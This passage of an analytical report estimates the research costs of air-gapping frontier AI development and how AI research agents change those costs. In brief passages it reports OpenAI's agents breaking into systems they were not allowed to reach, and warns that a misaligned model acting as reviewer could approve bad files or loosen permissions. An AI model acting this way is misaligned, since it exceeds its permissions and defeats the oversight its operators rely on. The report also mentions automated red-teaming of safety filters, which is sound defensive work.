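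The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the new policy leaves Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments on when to release a model. The company promises to make a good argument for safety, but he objects that "They decide what is a good argument." His complaint is about releases, but it applies equally to security. If Anthropic alone decides whether its competitors' protections are strong enough to match, it can always find a reason to put off an expensive change.

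Anthropic could answer some of this criticism by publishing what it learns from the prototype. If competitors knew, for example, that isolation reduced research output by 10 percent, they could judge whether a joint standard was worth negotiating. The smaller the reduction, the harder it would be to defend Anthropic's decision to wait for them. The company could publish an overall percentage without revealing how its defenses work.

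### What the security experts were judging

The experts who advised RAND on algorithmic insights also expected strong security to be costly. Twenty people took part in the May 2025 workshop, ten at a two-day meeting in San Francisco and ten in their own time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also conducted eight 45-minute interviews. They list four participants with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human spying and only one in AI research.

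Most of the people who agreed that the burden would be heavy would not bear it themselves. They may have underestimated how much AI researchers depend on quick experiments, or overestimated how much researchers would mind working in a locked room. Their worksheets included questions about how feasible various attacks were and how well security measures would work, but none about how much research output would be lost.

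The experts mainly disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs in a particular organization. Two people could both expect a company to lose a fifth of its output and still disagree, because one thought its secrets would stay valuable for years and the other thought rivals would discover them within months. Better productivity data would not resolve such a disagreement.

The experts also disagreed about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar measures were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against state spies. Intelligence veterans probably know from experience what working in such rooms is like. But intelligence agencies can choose staff who accept these conditions, while an AI company would be imposing them on employees who joined before the conditions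 existed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the costs to rise sharply after level 3. They compare level 3 to what security-conscious defense contractors already do. At level 5, a company can't make exceptions to the strictest rules even when its systems are down.

### A 2024 guess of a third of the budget

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that reaching level 5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division. He warned that the estimate was not well calibrated and did not break it down. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and later ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI.

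Ladish wanted companies to spend the money anyway, but he expected too few of them to do it. Companies that spent it would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't. Anthropic made essentially the same argument two years later. Ladish thought self-interest might lead companies to reach level 3, or in some cases level 4, because model weights are valuable property. For level 5, he favored a partnership between companies and the government.

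His guess is now out of date. He made it before RAND published its full report on model weights and two years before the draft SL5 standard, so he had no detailed design to price. It also covered spending on security, which can be high or low regardless of how much the security slows researchers. A company could spend a third of its budget without slowing them.

Secure rooms would account for very little of such a sum. At $7,500 to $15,000 per seat per year, rooms for 1,000 researchers would cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year. Most of the third would have to come from developing new security technology, protecting data centers and replacing hardware.

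Much of that spending would not grow in proportion to the company. A security program that cost $1 billion a year would take a third of a $3 billion budget but only 2 percent of a $50 billion one. Lost research time, however, would grow with the number of researchers. If an air gap makes every researcher 20 percent slower, the company loses a fifth of its research effort whether it employs 100 researchers or 5,000.

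## How AI that does research changes the cost

Isolation mostly burdens people, who commute, wait for reviewers and sometimes quit. But people do a shrinking share of the research at frontier developers, where AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) now write most of the code and run many of the experiments. An air gap affects these agents differently than it affects people.

### How much of the research AI does

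Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

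Agents also work more hours than people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a ratio of 3.1 to one for the company's research organization in mid-August, up from less than one to one before June. OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

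Agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing it. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in September, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

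The best outside estimate of the overall speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

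AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. The guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that a fivefold speedup would be enough.

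Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's result. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had barely changed its predictions (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive of their August forecasts had given that less than a 4 percent chance. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but Anthropic also considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as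 early 2027.

### Why agents could make isolation cheaper

When agents take over research work, the company has fewer people to vet, house in secure rooms and keep from leaving for rivals. It also has fewer personal phones and trips abroad to manage. Agents don't need desks, parking spaces or security clearances, and they can work on the isolated network all night. At $75,000 to $150,000 per secure seat, a developer that needed 200 people on its isolated network instead of 1,000 would save $60 million to $120 million in construction.

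Hiring could also become easier if AI lets a company employ fewer researchers. The company could choose people who don't mind security restrictions and avoid paying the large premiums needed to attract those who do. A small team is also easier to staff with people who can get security clearances. But so far, developers have mostly used agents to do more research rather than to employ fewer people, and Anthropic's technical staff has kept growing quickly.

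A frontier developer's own model is already inside the air gap. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as research nears full automation, more of a model's value will come from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. Keeping customers off the research network would then be a smaller commercial sacrifice.

Nearly automated laboratories are a primary use case for the draft SL5 standard, which lets agents run experiments outside the Weight Enclaves without a full human review of their code. An agent could therefore try dozens of variants of a training method in a morning without waiting for that review, as long as the variants don't need direct access to the protected weights.

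Agents may also make compartments hinder research less. A researcher who has learned one team's secrets can't forget them, which is why the strictest rules limit movement between teams. But a company can give an agent access to two compartments, let it answer one narrow question and then delete the agent's working memory. In RAND's example, such an agent could tell Dr. Chen within minutes how the other team's training recipe depends on the data. The company would still have to check that the answer didn't reveal the recipe, but the answer would be a few numbers, which are much easier to check than a conversation.

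### Why agents could make isolation more expensive

Agents look up documentation, download packages and read papers much faster than people. A company whose screening tools flag 10 percent of the files that 500 researchers bring in might need a little over eight full-time reviewers. If there are also 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as at OpenAI, and agents bring in as many files per workday as people do, the company would need 34. A good local mirror would remove many of these requests, but it would also have to keep up with agents that can try an unfamiliar package at any hour.

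The limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave could also become a problem. If an agent's model writes 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it sends out 400 bytes a second. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, the enclave could serve 2,500 agents at once. A company with 1,000 researchers and OpenAI's ratio would have an average of about 1,000 agents running over 24 hours. OpenAI's ratio more than tripled in under three months, so a limit that looks generous when the hardware is installed could soon be too tight. Compressing the text would be a better first step than raising the limit, because a limit of three megabytes per second would cut the time a thief needs to copy a two-terabyte model from 23 days to less than eight.

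Delays also set a developer back further as research speeds up. If its research is progressing twice as fast as before, a two-week interruption loses as much progress as a month-long one used to. A rival that stays connected moves further ahead in that time.

The largest problem may be the time of the people who supervise the agents. In the six months to July 2026, OpenAI's researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose a researcher starts eight such tasks at 6 p.m. and goes home. With remote access, she can answer an agent's question from there, but on an isolated network, four or more of the tasks could stall until she returns in the morning.

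At Anthropic, human attention already limits how much the company gets from its agents. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools to track the agents' work. In a guarded building, employees could use those tools only at a secure terminal, and a rule requiring escorts would also take up a second person's attention.

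### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems they were not supposed to reach, which gives developers another reason to isolate agents. The company's response provides some of the only published data on how tighter security affects research at a frontier developer.

On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. On August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to run Astra in higher-security research environments.

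The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently found other uses for most of the freed chips.

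The effect on research was probably larger than 2 percent. The researchers had presumably chosen to work on Astra because they thought it was the best use of their time, and the replacement projects may have been worth less. But OpenAI had been using most of Astra's computing power between July 20 and August 6 to test its security improvements, so some of the later decline may have occurred because those tests had finished.

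The figures are better evidence about isolating one model than about isolating a company. Researchers could switch to a less restricted model only because the strictest rules covered one class of model. They would not have that option if a company put its whole research network behind an air gap. OpenAI's environments were not described as air-gapped, and the figures cover computing power, not working hours or resignations.

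### When people become the slow part

Automation can make the same security rules more or less harmful, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the steps of a project run one after another and take 100 hours in total, 10 done by people and 90 by AI. Isolation doubles the time people need and doesn't affect the AI.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours in an open environment, 90 of them on work that AI can speed up, and isolation adds 10 hours to the remaining work. The isolated project takes 110 hours, so the company finishes about 9 percent fewer projects in a given time. If AI does its part ten times faster, those 90 hours become 9. The open project then takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours and the isolated one takes 9 + 20 = 29, so the isolated company finishes about 34 percent fewer projects.

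| Case | AI and computer time | Human time | Open total | Isolated total | Loss of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 110 hours | 9% |
| AI works ten times faster | 9 hours | 10 hours | 19 hours | 29 hours | 34% |
| Human steps also take half as long | 9 hours | 5 hours | 14 hours | 19 hours | 26% |
| Human steps also take a tenth as long | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 11 hours | 9% |
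| AI works ten times faster, but 40 hours are experiment runs that can't be shortened | 45 hours | 10 hours | 55 hours | 65 hours | 15% |

Isolation adds ten hours in both of the first two cases, but the percentage loss is larger in the second because the rest of the work takes less time. If the human steps shrink as much as the AI's, the loss falls back to 9 percent, and if people are no longer needed, it disappears.

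The isolated company with fast AI still finishes in 29 hours work that used to take 100. The slowdown might not matter much if the company had no competitors, but a connected rival with the same AI would finish about three projects for every two the isolated company finished.

The last row matters because AI can't speed up every experiment. OpenAI warns that computing power also limits progress and may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. When runs are long, human delays make up a smaller share of the iteration time in the formula, so a developer short of chips would lose less to isolation than the 34 percent figure.

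Agents can also work on something else while they wait for a person, and unlike a researcher, they don't need 15 minutes to remember where they left off. If the company had enough useful projects, its total output would fall less than the table implies, but an urgent project would still finish late.

If missing documentation and file checks also made the agents' part take a quarter longer, the isolated fast project would need 31.25 hours, and the loss would rise from 34 to 39 percent. Most of the time added by isolation would still come from people.

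Doubling also overstates the delay for some human steps and understates it for others. A researcher can decide which problem matters while out for a walk, so a locked building hardly slows that down. Approving a file transfer or getting a stuck agent running again could take many times longer if she has gone home. A company should therefore look first for approvals and interventions it can remove.

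Human judgment may also become less of a bottleneck, since people may have to step in less often. Anthropic studied 129 research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a better next step. An AI judge that knew how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for a newer model in April 2026. The study only covered moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so it doesn't show that the models have better judgment in general.

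### Using AI to reduce the friction

AI that does research increases the number of checks needed, but it could also speed up some of them. In the example with 34 reviewers, a company would need only three or four if AI could safely clear nine out of ten flagged files. AI may be even more useful for checking results before they leave the isolated environment, because a model that helped with the research may have enough context to identify paragraphs that reveal an algorithmic insight. It could approve clearly harmless cases in seconds and send the rest to a person.

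AI reviewers still miss a lot. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. A test on past changes found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website. This is a useful gain, because human engineers had missed all of these bugs. Hostile files that an attacker has disguised are harder to find than ordinary bugs, and detectors still can't reliably catch them.

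AI that does research can also test the defenses. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The company compared it with outside hackers on eight questions and three generations of filters. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human attempt, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. An isolated company could test its own file screening this way before relying on it, but a state with a comparable model could find weaknesses just as quickly.

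Finer permissions would let researchers do more without asking. Many companies give people broad access because working out which files and commands each program needs is too tedious. Linux has supported detailed rules for decades through tools such as SELinux, but someone has to write the rules, run the program, see what breaks and try again. An AI agent can do this quickly, however tedious it is. The company could then let a program run without separate approval, because its narrow permissions would keep it from doing much harm.

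Agents could also take over tasks that now require people to have dangerous access. An engineer who needs to fix a fault in a Weight Enclave could describe the problem to an agent inside it, without ever being able to copy the weights. The company would then have fewer custodians to vet, but it would have to trust the agent instead and make sure that nobody could manipulate it into doing something harmful.

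Companies could review some changes after researchers make them instead of requiring approval first. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. If this works, researchers could make low-risk, reversible changes immediately and answer questions about them later. Transfers off the network would still need approval first, because the company can't undo a leak.

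Replacing outside software is probably the easiest of these jobs to automate. Agents could write internal versions of the features that staff use in small hosted products. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Agents could do similar work to replace minor dependencies that no engineer has time to replace. The company would have to maintain the new software, but it would have fewer outside updates to bring in and check.

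Agents can also help people use unfamiliar internal systems. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance has fallen this year as coding agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding sessions. Help from agents would be especially valuable behind an air gap, where researchers can't search the web for an error message and may be using software that is new to them.

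The main weakness of all these tools is that they are inside the network. A compromised model could approve bad files, loosen permissions or ignore suspicious records thousands of times. Thiergart and colleagues recognize misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but this version of their draft includes no measures specifically for them. A company that replaces human reviewers with AI may therefore have to spend some of the savings on checking the AI.

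### When people and agents are both essential

Total costs will probably be highest while developers need both people and agents, because they then have to pay for secure rooms, vetting and retention for researchers as well as file screening, outbound capacity and monitoring for agents. Each researcher also becomes harder to replace. If someone who directs ten agents resigns over a travel rule, the developer loses the person who knew the purpose of all ten lines of work.

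When AI has made research faster, each percentage point of output lost to isolation amounts to more research, and securing the agents adds a further cost. The percentage loss itself won't necessarily be highest in that case. If people did all the work and isolation doubled the time it took them, output would fall by half, which is worse than any case in the table.

Construction time makes this period hard to plan for. If a secure office takes two years to build, one that a company starts in December 2026 will open in December 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, agents could be doing most of the research by then, and the company would have far more seats than it needs. If they are wrong, a company that built only a few seats would have to leave many of its researchers outside the secure office.

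A developer could avoid some of the expense of isolation by waiting until AI researchers let it work with few people, but its research would be unprotected in the meantime. Waiting would save the most money during the period when a theft would matter most. Lifland and colleagues think that if a developer trained such an AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

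Another option is to isolate the agents first. They would work behind the air gap with the protected model, while most people stayed on a connected network and sent in requests through a narrow, checked interface. The company would need fewer secure seats at the start and could add more if people were needed for longer than expected. This arrangement would suit routine experiments with short numerical results, but it would work badly for tasks that need frequent intervention, because every question from a stuck agent would have to cross the boundary.

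Even a fully automated laboratory would need some people on site to replace broken machines and respond to emergencies. Keeping two authorized people there around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or between eight and nine full-time jobs at each site, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.
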